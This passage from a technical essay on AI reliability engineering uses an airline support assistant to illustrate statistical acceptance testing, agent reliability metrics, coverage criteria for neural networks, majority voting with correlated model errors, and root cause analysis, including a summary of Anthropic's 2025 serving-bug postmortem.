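Zhao gives an example of a complete claim for a customer-support service. The operator accepts a version only if the upper 95% confidence bound on serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%. The threshold is invented, but it would suit the airline. Suppose testers draw independent conversations from the operational profile, judge them without error, and find no serious failure. By the run-count formula used earlier for the illness message, they need

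$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.975} \approx 118.3$$

so 119 clean conversations are enough. If the true failure rate were 2.5% or more, a run this long without a failure would occur at most 5% of the time. With one serious failure in the sample, they would need 188 conversations in total.

The test will also often reject good services. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1%, well inside the limit, has only a 30% chance of getting through 119 conversations without a failure. Rejection would not show that it is too dangerous to use. Zhao makes the same point with an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, which neither support acceptance nor prove that the limit is exceeded.

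Testers need more conversations when the judge is imperfect. If the judge misses one serious failure in five, a true failure rate of 2.5% looks like 2%, and the testers need 149 conversations without a flag.

Clustering can cost much more. Suppose the testers take several conversations from each customer. A customer with an unusual kind of ticket may get the same wrong answer every time, while another never will. Survey statisticians allow for this with a factor called the design effect:

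$$n_{\text{clustered}} \approx n\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of conversations per customer, and $\rho$ measures how alike one customer's outcomes are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always the same).

| $\rho$ | 5 conversations per customer | 10 conversations per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 119 |
| 0.1 | 167 | 227 |
| 0.2 | 215 | 334 |
| 0.5 | 357 | 655 |
| 1 | 595 | 1,190 |

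The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide for a test with no failures. The last row is exact, because each customer then provides one piece of information however often they write. If testers ignored the correlation and stopped at 119 conversations, with five per customer and $\rho = 0.2$, they would have the equivalent of about 66 independent conversations. That supports an upper limit of about 4.4%, well above the 2.5% they meant to show. Taking one conversation from each of 119 customers avoids this problem, but a faulty retrieval index could still affect all of them on the same day.

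### Very low failure rates

For some systems 2.5% is far too high. Civil aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In 1993 two papers showed that testing cannot support such a figure for software. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated that showing a rate below one per billion hours with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand computers in parallel would still take 340 years. They also argued that redundancy does not solve the problem. Engineers could multiply the failure probabilities of separately written versions only if the versions failed independently, and confirming that to the required precision would take just as much testing.

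Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini approached the question through what an observer should believe after a clean test. Someone with no strong prior opinion who has seen a system run for a certain time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for the same time again. HIP-LLM's simplest formula gives the same answer for conversations. Starting from a uniform prior, after $N$ successes and no failures the expected chance of another $n$ successes is

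$$\frac{N+1}{N+n+1}$$

After 119 clean conversations, the chance that the next 119 will also be clean is 120/239, or about 50%. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a careful development process or experience with similar products, and concluded that it could not bridge a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Unlike an aircraft operator, the operator of a chat service can run thousands of tests at once. Suppose the airline wanted to show that the assistant discloses another customer's data in fewer than one conversation in a million. It could afford to generate the three million conversations without a disclosure that this would require. At two minutes each, clerks would need 100,000 hours to read them, and the airline might well replace the model before they finished. A judge model could read them instead, but it would need an extremely low error rate of its own.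 The test conversations would also have to match real ones closely enough to include whatever rare circumstances cause a disclosure.

### Records from the field

A system receives more demands in actual use than in any test, and the operational profile of actual use is correct by definition. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that established methods for collecting and analysing evidence from use still apply to AI if engineers reinterpret some of the terms.

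| Classical method | What changes for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Reliability over time | the required function includes retrieval, tool calls and reasoning as well as the answer |
| Accelerated testing | the stress is reworded queries, injected errors or hostile content in place of heat or vibration |
| Change detection | successive records depend on one another, which breaks the simplest statistical tests |
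| Recurrent-event models | exposure may be miles, task-hours or tool calls |
| Reliability growth | the repair may be retraining, a new policy or a stricter filter |

They also carry over FMEA and the written reliability case. Their required function is demanding, since they count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. They count it as a success when a model detects a gap in its reasoning and passes the question to a person.

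Most public records of AI failures lack exposure data. For instance, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the Moffatt case without knowing how many customers asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. Pan and colleagues therefore use such incidents only to classify causes.

Self-driving cars have better records, because companies testing in California report both their mileage and their disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's disengagements per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month (estimated slope −0.021, standard error 0.011). But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 0.016, so the decline was no longer distinguishable from zero. Cruise and Pony AI still showed a decline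 after the same correction. An airline that counted complaints each month could make the same mistake of treating them as independent, since one bad retrieval update may produce dozens at once.

### Consistency and correctness

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses the word "reliability" more broadly. In it, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure aspects of an agent's behaviour that an average success rate hides, where an agent is a model that acts through tools. They define twelve metrics along four dimensions:

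- Consistency covers whether repeated runs agree in their outcome, in the kinds of action taken, in the order of those actions and in the resources used.
- Robustness compares success under normal conditions with success when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the instructions.
- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results, through calibration, the ability to tell successes from failures, and a score that combines both.
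- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a constraint and how much harm follows.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, including refunds and booking changes. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times, with temperature set to zero where the provider allowed it. The team also wrote five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the tools' data.

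Overall reliability scores rose only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed on a second attempt at a task they had already solved. They chose similar kinds of action each time but in varying order. Most handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when the instructions were rephrased. Calibration improved in recent models, but their ability to tell successes from failures did not improve on GAIA. The newest models broke fewer constraints, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation for every model.

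The metrics deliberately leave out accuracy, so the small rise doesn't show that newer agents fail about as often as older ones. Outcome consistency for a task is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. If a new version goes from no successes to four, its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36 while its failure rate drops from 100% to 20%, which makes it much more reliable in Zhao's sense. Rabanser and colleagues describe their scheme as a working measure, not a redefinition of reliability.

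The scores are useful for deciding how to deploy an agent. An agent that errs unpredictably on one task in ten can be acceptable if a clerk checks every refund, but not if an airline lets it pay refunds unsupervised. The test is too small to show that severe harm is rare. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, and even if all of them were harmless and independent, they would only support an upper limit of about 2.3% on the rate of harm, at 95% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the rest could still have a good average.

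### Success half the time

The 50% time horizon, a widely quoted measure of AI progress, uses a much lower standard. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the time a skilled person takes on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, an evaluation organisation, continues the series. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

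A longer horizon usually means fewer failures on a task of fixed length. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to task length. If a model's 50% horizon is 27 hours and its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, the curve implies success on about 94% of one-hour tasks. A model that fails half the time at its 50% horizon can still be useful if a program can check the results and discard the failures.

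Task lengths are much harder to estimate from the curve at the high success rates that dependability requires. On the same assumptions, the model succeeds 97.5% of the time on tasks that take about 23 minutes. If the 80% horizon were a tenth of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth, that length would fall to less than four minutes. Estimates of the 80% horizon vary by this much. In March, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizon for recent models, while the forum analysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published figures are about ten times too high, because METR does not model how tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the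 result.

The tasks also come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so their mix does not match the airline's operational profile. And a model with a 50% success rate may fail some tasks every time and others only sometimes. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

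## Coverage: how much have the tests exercised, and how much do the safeguards catch?

Suppose the airline's engineers report 95% coverage for both their tests and the filter that screens the assistant's replies. Test coverage is the share of some defined set, such as the lines of a program, that the tests exercise. Fault-tolerance coverage is the probability that a safeguard works, given that the fault or error it is meant for has occurred. Either figure means little unless the engineers also state what it is a percentage of. Avižienis and colleagues connect the two through a more general notion of coverage, which is how well the situations in which engineers analyse a system represent those it will meet in use.

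### Lines, branches and conditions

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. In the refund program, a single test at 10 hours executes all of them, because the comparison is true and the program then sets the refund. Branch coverage also requires each decision to go both ways, so the tester adds a test at 30 hours. The program gives the right refund in both tests. The suite now has 100% statement and branch coverage, but it has missed the wrong sign, which changes the refund only at exactly 24 hours.

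A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), applies to decisions that combine several conditions. Suppose a refund requires that the passenger cancelled in time and that the flight has not left. Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, would cover both branches, but they would pass even if the programmer had forgotten to check whether the flight had left. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which here takes three: both true, only the first false, and only the second false. Aviation guidelines call for MC/DC in software whose failure could be catastrophic.

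High coverage is weak evidence that a program is correct, as the refund program shows. Low coverage is much more informative. A programmer wrote each unexecuted branch to handle some case, and no test so far could have revealed a fault in it. The tester also knows to look next for an input that reaches the branch.

None of this applies to the code that runs a generative model. A message about lost luggage goes through almost the same program steps as a message about illness, and only the numbers differ. One request can therefore cover nearly all of the code that computes the reply.

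### Counting neurons

Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron is a small unit of a network that combines its inputs into one number, its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test input:

$$NC(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \text{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ is the set of test inputs, and $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, rescaled from 0 to 1 within its layer. If a test activates four of a network's six neurons above 0 but only one above 0.75, neuron coverage is 67% at the lower threshold and 17% at the higher one.

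The DeepXplore software altered inputs both to raise neuron coverage and to make similar networks disagree, which is a form of differential testing. It found thousands of wrong outputs in 15 networks with a total of 132,057 neurons. Some of those outputs would have made a self-driving car hit a guard rail.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also adapted MC/DC, introducing four criteria for pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) explains that for one of these, sign-sign coverage, a tester must show that a change of sign in one neuron can by itself change the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

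Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to code coverage. A branch separates cases that a programmer meant to treat differently, while a neuron may contribute to many unrelated behaviours. The tester also picks the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated, and a neuron that stays below 0.75 still takes part in the computation. A failure can also come from a combination of activations even though other tests have activated every neuron in it.

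### Does neuron coverage find failures?

Li and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, offered another explanation for the early successes. They argued that earlier tools had probably found errors by searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err, and that coverage contributed little. Adversarial examples turned up throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide into cells, while natural inputs were sparse.

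Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the connection directly in a larger experiment, reported in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* To two standard methods for making adversarial images, they added a term that rewards more even activation, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks that classify images or steer cars. They then measured how neuron coverage related to three properties of a suite.

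| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlations, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that make the network err | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images look | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the network's outputs are spread | 3 | 21 |

Test suites with higher coverage often found fewer errors and contained stranger images. Harel-Canada and colleagues report this as a lack of correlation and don't conclude that the measure is useless. They also cite evidence that code coverage correlates poorly with finding defects in ordinary programs. But low code coverage still identifies untested code, while it is unclear what an inactive neuron identifies. All the "defects" in their study were successful adversarial attacks, so the result is little evidence about errors on natural inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022)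 describes a separate study in which Yan and colleagues used a coverage-driven tool to generate examples for retraining. Coverage rose without a matching rise in the quality of the networks.

Before measuring coverage in a language model, testers have to decide what counts as a neuron. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, treated the outputs of two kinds of module inside each layer as neurons and averaged them over all the tokens in a text. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. In one copy, small changes such as "Htow" for "How" left the model's answer the same. In the other, similar changes such as "medicwne" for "medicine" made it wrong. If coverage responds to errors, adding the second kind of copy should raise it much more than adding the first.

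Coverage rose only slightly more with the harmful changes than with the harmless ones, by about 0.3 percentage points on average. In models built like today's chat assistants, boundary coverage, which counts neurons that leave the range of activations seen in training, rose by 21.6 points with the harmless changes and by 22.1 with the harmful ones. Several of the small differences were statistically significant, so coverage does respond to errors, but most of the increase comes from unfamiliar text of any kind. In BERT, an older language model, the unaltered texts already brought plain neuron coverage to 100% at a threshold of 0.25, so the changes could not raise it further.

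Coverage did better as a measure of variety. It rose with the spread of the texts in 26 of 33 configurations and with the balance between categories in 30 of 33. That could help the airline notice that a test suite is repetitive, although counting topics would take less work. Ren and colleagues tested models much smaller and older than current ones, the largest with 7 billion weights.

NLC, one of the newer criteria they tried, measures how activations vary together across a test suite, so unlike coverage, its score can fall when tests are added. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a review of the criterion, criticizes this and NLC's dependence on the order of the tests.

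The most recent proposals replace neurons with features that people can interpret more easily. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage as the share of task-relevant features that the data activate. But the list can change with the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different amounts of activity from one model and compared their features with those from a much longer run. Only 2% matched under a strict criterion after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% after 50 million. Two testers with the same model and test suite could therefore be measuring coverage of largely different lists. Some features may also be dead, so that no realistic text activates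 them. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) found almost complete coverage in some first layers but less in deeper ones, a pattern that rare or dead features would produce.

Even a stable list of features would include only what the model learned in training. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage may only show that the test set shares the training set's biases. If the airline's model never learned to distinguish refundable tickets from non-refundable ones, it has no neuron or feature for the distinction, so no internal measure will show it as uncovered.

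### Covering inputs and rules

Testers can instead define coverage over the inputs or the rules. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, argue for using such a criterion alongside structural ones, partly because developers retrain models often and repeating the structural measurements takes substantial resources.

| What the tester counts | Denominator | What full coverage can miss |
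|---|---|---|
| Branches | both outcomes of every decision in the code | wrong results at untested values |
| Neurons | units of one trained network | anything the network never learned to distinguish |
| Input classes | a list that the tester wrote | classes nobody thought of |
| Operational domain | the conditions in which the system is meant to work | rare combinations of conditions |
| Behaviour document | its clauses | conflicts between clauses |
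| Planted faults | artificial faults that the tester chose | real faults of other kinds |

For the assistant, input classes might combine 12 topics, 8 ticket types, 6 languages and 4 kinds of chat history, which makes 2,304 combinations. The airline could test them all, or test only enough to cover every pair of values, such as "illness" with "Portuguese". There are 320 such pairs, and covering them takes at least 96 messages.

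One message per combination is not enough for a model that samples its outputs. The tester needs 149 runs, by the earlier calculation, to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 2% of runs. Across 2,304 combinations, that comes to 343,296 runs. A coverage report for a sampling model therefore needs to give both the share of classes tested and the number of runs in each.

The operational domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as dry motorways by daylight for a self-driving car. Light and rain vary continuously, so testers have to divide them into bands to measure coverage, and the percentage depends on where they set the boundaries. They can also weight each class of conditions by how often it occurs. If tests cover 60 of 100 classes of message, and those 60 account for 97% of real messages, coverage is 60% by class and 97% by traffic. The second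 figure is closer to what Avižienis and colleagues mean by representativeness, but the untested 3% could include all the messages about illness.

Test coverage of a behaviour document can be measured as the share of its clauses that have been tested. Guo and Wolfe's 596 prompts for OpenAI's Model Spec test all 225 clauses, with an average of fewer than three prompts per clause. But Zhang and colleagues found problems where principles conflict, and 225 clauses form 25,200 pairs. Most pairs never conflict, but someone would have to read them to find out which do.

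### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing checks whether a program's tests would detect a fault, which coverage does not measure. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small artificial fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test gives a different result than it gave on the original program. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original.

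A tester makes five mutants of the refund program, which has two tests, at 10 and 30 hours. Four mutants replace `<` with `>`, `>=`, `==` or `<=`, and the fifth starts `amount` at 1 instead of 0. The tests kill all of them except the one with `<=`, for a score of 80%. To kill that one, the tester needs an input on which `<` and `<=` differ, and the only one is 24 hours. Branch coverage had not shown that this test was missing. When the tester adds it, the program refunds 0 where the policy requires 300, which reveals the original fault.

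Researchers have built similar tools for neural networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) explains that one of them, DeepMutation, can alter a trained model directly, without retraining it. Planting faults that resemble real ones is difficult. Changing `<=` to `<` in a program imitates a mistake that programmers easily make, but changing a weight doesn't imitate a typing error, because training sets the weights. Anand's editing experiments suggest that the choice of change matters, since deliberate edits damaged a model's judgement of evidence while random changes of the same size did almost no harm. Tests that catch random mutants might therefore miss a fault that training causes.

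The airline could plant more realistic faults in the rest of the service configuration. It could cut the refund page short, change "24 hours" to "48 hours", or add a line to the system prompt that encourages generous answers. It would then need a rule for when a test suite has detected a fault. Suppose the suite sends 100 messages about illness and raises an alarm at five or more invented refunds. If the model invents refunds at the normal rate of 2%, the suite raises a false alarm in about 5% of runs. If a planted fault doubles the rate to 4%, the suite raises the alarm in only 37% of runs. Because the tests kill such a mutant in some runs and not others, the score has to come from repeated runs.

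### How much a safeguard catches

Engineers also plant errors to test safeguards, and they call this fault injection. If the assistant invents refunds in a share $q$ of its replies and a filter catches a share $c$ of those, the share that reaches customers is

$$r=q(1-c)$$

With $q$ at 2% and $c$ at 90%, one reply in 500 still contains a false promise. The airline can estimate $c$ by running the filter on the 200 invented refunds from its earlier test. That would show only how well the filter handles replies to that one message. A filter tuned to the phrase "medical refund" might miss "we can look into returning your fare".

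Avižienis and colleagues trace poor coverage to several sources. The safeguard may have faults of its own. Its designers may have assumed the wrong kind of failure, as with the filter that matches only one phrase. They may also have assumed that failures are independent when a common cause produces them together. A wrong assumption of independence matters most when engineers multiply probabilities. If a second filter also catches 90% and the two miss errors independently, together they catch 99% and $r$ falls to 0.02%. If the second catches only half of what the first misses, $r$ is 0.1%, five times as high.

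Whether copies of a system help depends on the fault. An identical spare protects against wear, as with the relays. For elusive faults in a program, Avižienis and colleagues report that rolling back and retrying is often enough, since the circumstances that triggered the fault have usually passed. Tolerating a solid fault requires design diversity, the use of separate designs that do the same job.

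### Three replies and a vote

The scattered assistant, which has a 2% chance of inventing a refund in any reply, resembles a program with an elusive fault. Suppose the service draws three replies to each message, extracts from each whether it promises a refund, and follows the majority. The vote goes wrong if at least two of the three are wrong:

$$3(0.02)^2(0.98)+(0.02)^3\approx 0.12\%$$

This cuts the failure rate to about a seventeenth but takes three times as much computation. The consistent assistant gives the same wrong reply all three times, so its failure rate stays at 2%.

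Most real messages will fall between these extremes.

| Chance that one reply is wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of a very large number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12% | almost never |
| 30% | 21.6% | almost never |
| 60% | 64.8% | almost always |
| 100% | 100% | always |

Majority voting raises the failure rate on any message that the assistant gets wrong more than half the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Drawing more answers from the same model cannot bring the rate below that share. To go lower, the airline needs voters that get different messages wrong.

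### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In 1834 Lardner advised repeating calculations by different methods, which assumes that different methods fail in different places. In software the idea became N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. If the programs fail independently, two are very unlikely to fail on the same input.

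*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

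Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject it with 99% confidence.

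About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Some parts of the problem were hard in a way that misled several people; the students had not copied from one another, and shared failures occurred across the two universities.

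Diversity still reduced failures. From the published counts, we can calculate how often a majority vote would have failed, averaged over every possible trio of the 27 programs. A single program failed on about 702 inputs per million on average, while a majority of a trio failed on about 37, roughly a 19-fold reduction. Had the programs failed independently, the figure would have been about one per million, a reduction of more than 600-fold, so assuming independence would have greatly overstated the benefit.

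Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small differences in how teams develop their programs would do little to prevent shared failures. The method was always expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models now produce extra versions cheaply, and people are experimenting with it again.

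### Do different language models fail together?

The airline could get its three replies from models made by three different companies. But those companies trained their models on much of the same web text, so the training data for all three may include the same pages about other airlines' medical refunds.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different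 companies.

The measure is limited because a tempting wrong option will attract models that otherwise have little in common, and any mistake in the answer key would make correct models look as if they shared an error. It also doesn't show how often two models are wrong at the same time. But it is still relevant to voting, because a voter passes an error on without warning when two wrong replies match. If the replies differ, the voter finds no majority and can call a clerk.

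*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but voting could not identify which one.

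Questions that every model gets wrong set the hardest limit. If that happens on a share $\beta$ of questions, neither a vote nor a program that picks one of the models' answers can be right more often than $1-\beta$. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured $\beta$ for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere between 3% and 8%.

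Chen also used the correlations between pairs of models, which developers usually report, to calculate how many shared failures to expect. The expected rate was about 2.1%, and the observed rate was about two and a half times as high. Pairwise correlations can't reveal a cause that makes the whole group fail at once. In a smaller pool of 15 models, choosing different providers helped only a little. The average correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different ones.

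*Odds Law* gives a rough conversion from correlation to the number of independent voters that a committee is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

Here $n$ is the number of voters and $\gamma$ is the correlation between their votes. When $\gamma$ is 0.46, three models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Even when $\gamma$ is 0.1, a thousand models are equivalent to about ten. The formula measures the spread of the votes, so it doesn't account for questions that every model gets wrong, and the real benefit may be even smaller.

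Diversity among models can still help. Chen found that a mixed group beat repeated draws from one model when the members were about equally good. The Colombian vote did worse than its best member partly because weaker models' votes counted equally. Correlated votes can also inform a decision. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models and uses it to choose how many votes to require when one kind of mistake is worse than another.

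A false promise costs the airline more than a needless call to a clerk, so the airline could let the assistant promise a refund only if all three replies agree, and send the rest to staff. If the three models err independently and each is right 98% of the time, about 6% of customers who are owed a refund would have to wait for a clerk, and a false promise would get through only 0.0008% of the time. The second figure depends entirely on independence, because a message that misleads all three models produces a unanimous false promise.

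Shared errors also weaken a filter that is another language model. Kim and colleagues had language models judge other models' answers. They found that the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. The filter could therefore catch nearly all the false promises that engineers write for a test but fewer of those that the assistant produces, so the airline should measure the filter's coverage on the assistant's own errors.

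Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make their designs fail differently. The airline could do the same with a short program that holds back any reply promising money unless the booking system confirms that the passenger cancelled within 24 hours. Because the program isn't trained on other airlines' websites, an appealing story about illness cannot affect its result, though it could miss a promise in unusual words. It would also need its own copy of the refund rule, because if the assistant, the two other models and the program all rely on the same outdated refund page, they will all be wrong in the same way.

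## Root cause analysis: where does the explanation of a failure stop?

If a false promise gets past every filter and a customer claims the money, the airline will want to know why. In root cause analysis, investigators trace a failure back through its causes until they reach one whose removal, in their judgement, will prevent a recurrence, and they call it the root cause. Judgement is also part of the 2004 taxonomy's definition of a fault as an "adjudged or hypothesized" cause, and Avižienis and colleagues warn that finding the causes of a failure "can be a very subtle process".

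A popular technique from Toyota, the "five whys", has investigators ask why something happened, then ask why about the answer, and so on about five times. For the refund program, the questions might go like this:

| Question | Answer | Remedy for someone who stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the passenger get nothing? | The comparison uses `<` | Change the sign |
| Why is the sign wrong? | The programmer misread "no more than 24 hours" | Have a colleague check code against policy |
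| Why did nobody notice? | No test used exactly 24 hours | Add boundary tests |
| Why did no test use it? | The airline has no testing standard | Write one |

All four answers are true. Changing the sign repairs this program, while a testing standard may prevent failures in future programs. Human Reliability's *Beyond "root cause: human error"* (2026) makes this case with a 2016 chemical release in Atchison, Kansas. Someone connected a road tanker to the wrong point, and the release affected eleven thousand people. Investigators who stop at the slip can recommend little except more care. Human Reliability, a safety consultancy, doesn't insist on finding the deepest cause every time, but argues that going deeper gives investigators more things to change and makes the repair last longer.

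### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, has long argued against searching for a single root cause. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she points out that a chain of events can always be traced further back, so the stopping point is arbitrary. Investigators may stop at an event because it is familiar, it broke a rule, they know how to correct it, or going further would embarrass someone. Her *CAST Handbook* (2019), condensed in the Entropic Thoughts blog post *Root Cause Analysis?*, uses the term "root cause seduction" for the appeal of a single cause. People correct that cause and feel in control, but leave the conditions for the next accident in place.

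People can also decide who is to blame before the analysis begins. AHRQ, a US health agency, describes a hospital where an error harmed a transplant patient. The surgeon complained angrily about incompetence, and when the patient safety officer tried to discuss possible problems in the hospital's systems, everyone involved had already decided that the anaesthesiologist was at fault. An airline could do the same by writing "the model hallucinated" in the incident report, which blames the supplier and describes the failure without explaining it.

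The usual reply is that engineers have to change something, and a long list of contributing factors doesn't tell them what. Lucas (1994), in *Root cause analysis of accidents*, holds that effective prevention depends on establishing root causes, though the practice has many pitfalls. The British Safety Council accepts that events would rarely end the same way if they were rerun, but still sees a solid case for some root cause analysis, because it makes people ask about more than who made the mistake. Leveson's own method also ends in recommendations. She objects to stopping at one cause, so she and her critics can agree that investigators should change several things and explain why they stopped where they did.

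### A test for a proposed cause

Investigators can still test a proposed cause. If they remove it and hold everything else fixed, the failure should go away, and if they put it back, the failure should return. For a service that samples its replies, they have to compare rates. If the failure rate is $r_1$ with the proposed cause in place and $r_0$ without it, the share of failures that depended on it is at least

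$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1}$$

In the earlier example, deleting the line "Always offer the customer a way forward" from the system prompt cut the rate of invented refunds from 2% to 0.5%, so at least 75% of them would not have occurred without that line. The calculation can't show whether a particular customer's invented refund was among them.

Such shares can add up to more than 100%. Suppose that adding "illness is no exception" to the refund page also cuts the rate to 0.5%. Then at least 75% of the false promises depended on the prompt, and at least 75% depended on the missing sentence. Many needed both, so the airline can't use these percentages to divide the blame. The test alone also doesn't show which cause is the "root". Calling a cause the root includes a prediction that fixing it will keep the failure from returning, even after the next update.

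### Three faults in the serving software

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) blames three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that served the models:

- From 5 August, a routing fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer contexts. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.
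- From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters.
- New sampling code exposed a hidden compiler fault that could drop the most probable token. Anthropic withdrew the code model by model between 4 and 12 September.

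The share of misrouted requests jumped from 0.8% to 16% after a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across servers. Both that change and the routing fault pass the counterfactual test for the worst hour, since removing either one would have left far fewer requests misrouted. Anthropic calls only the routing fault a bug. That is reasonable, because the change would have been harmless if the routing had worked, but it is still a decision about where to stop the explanation.

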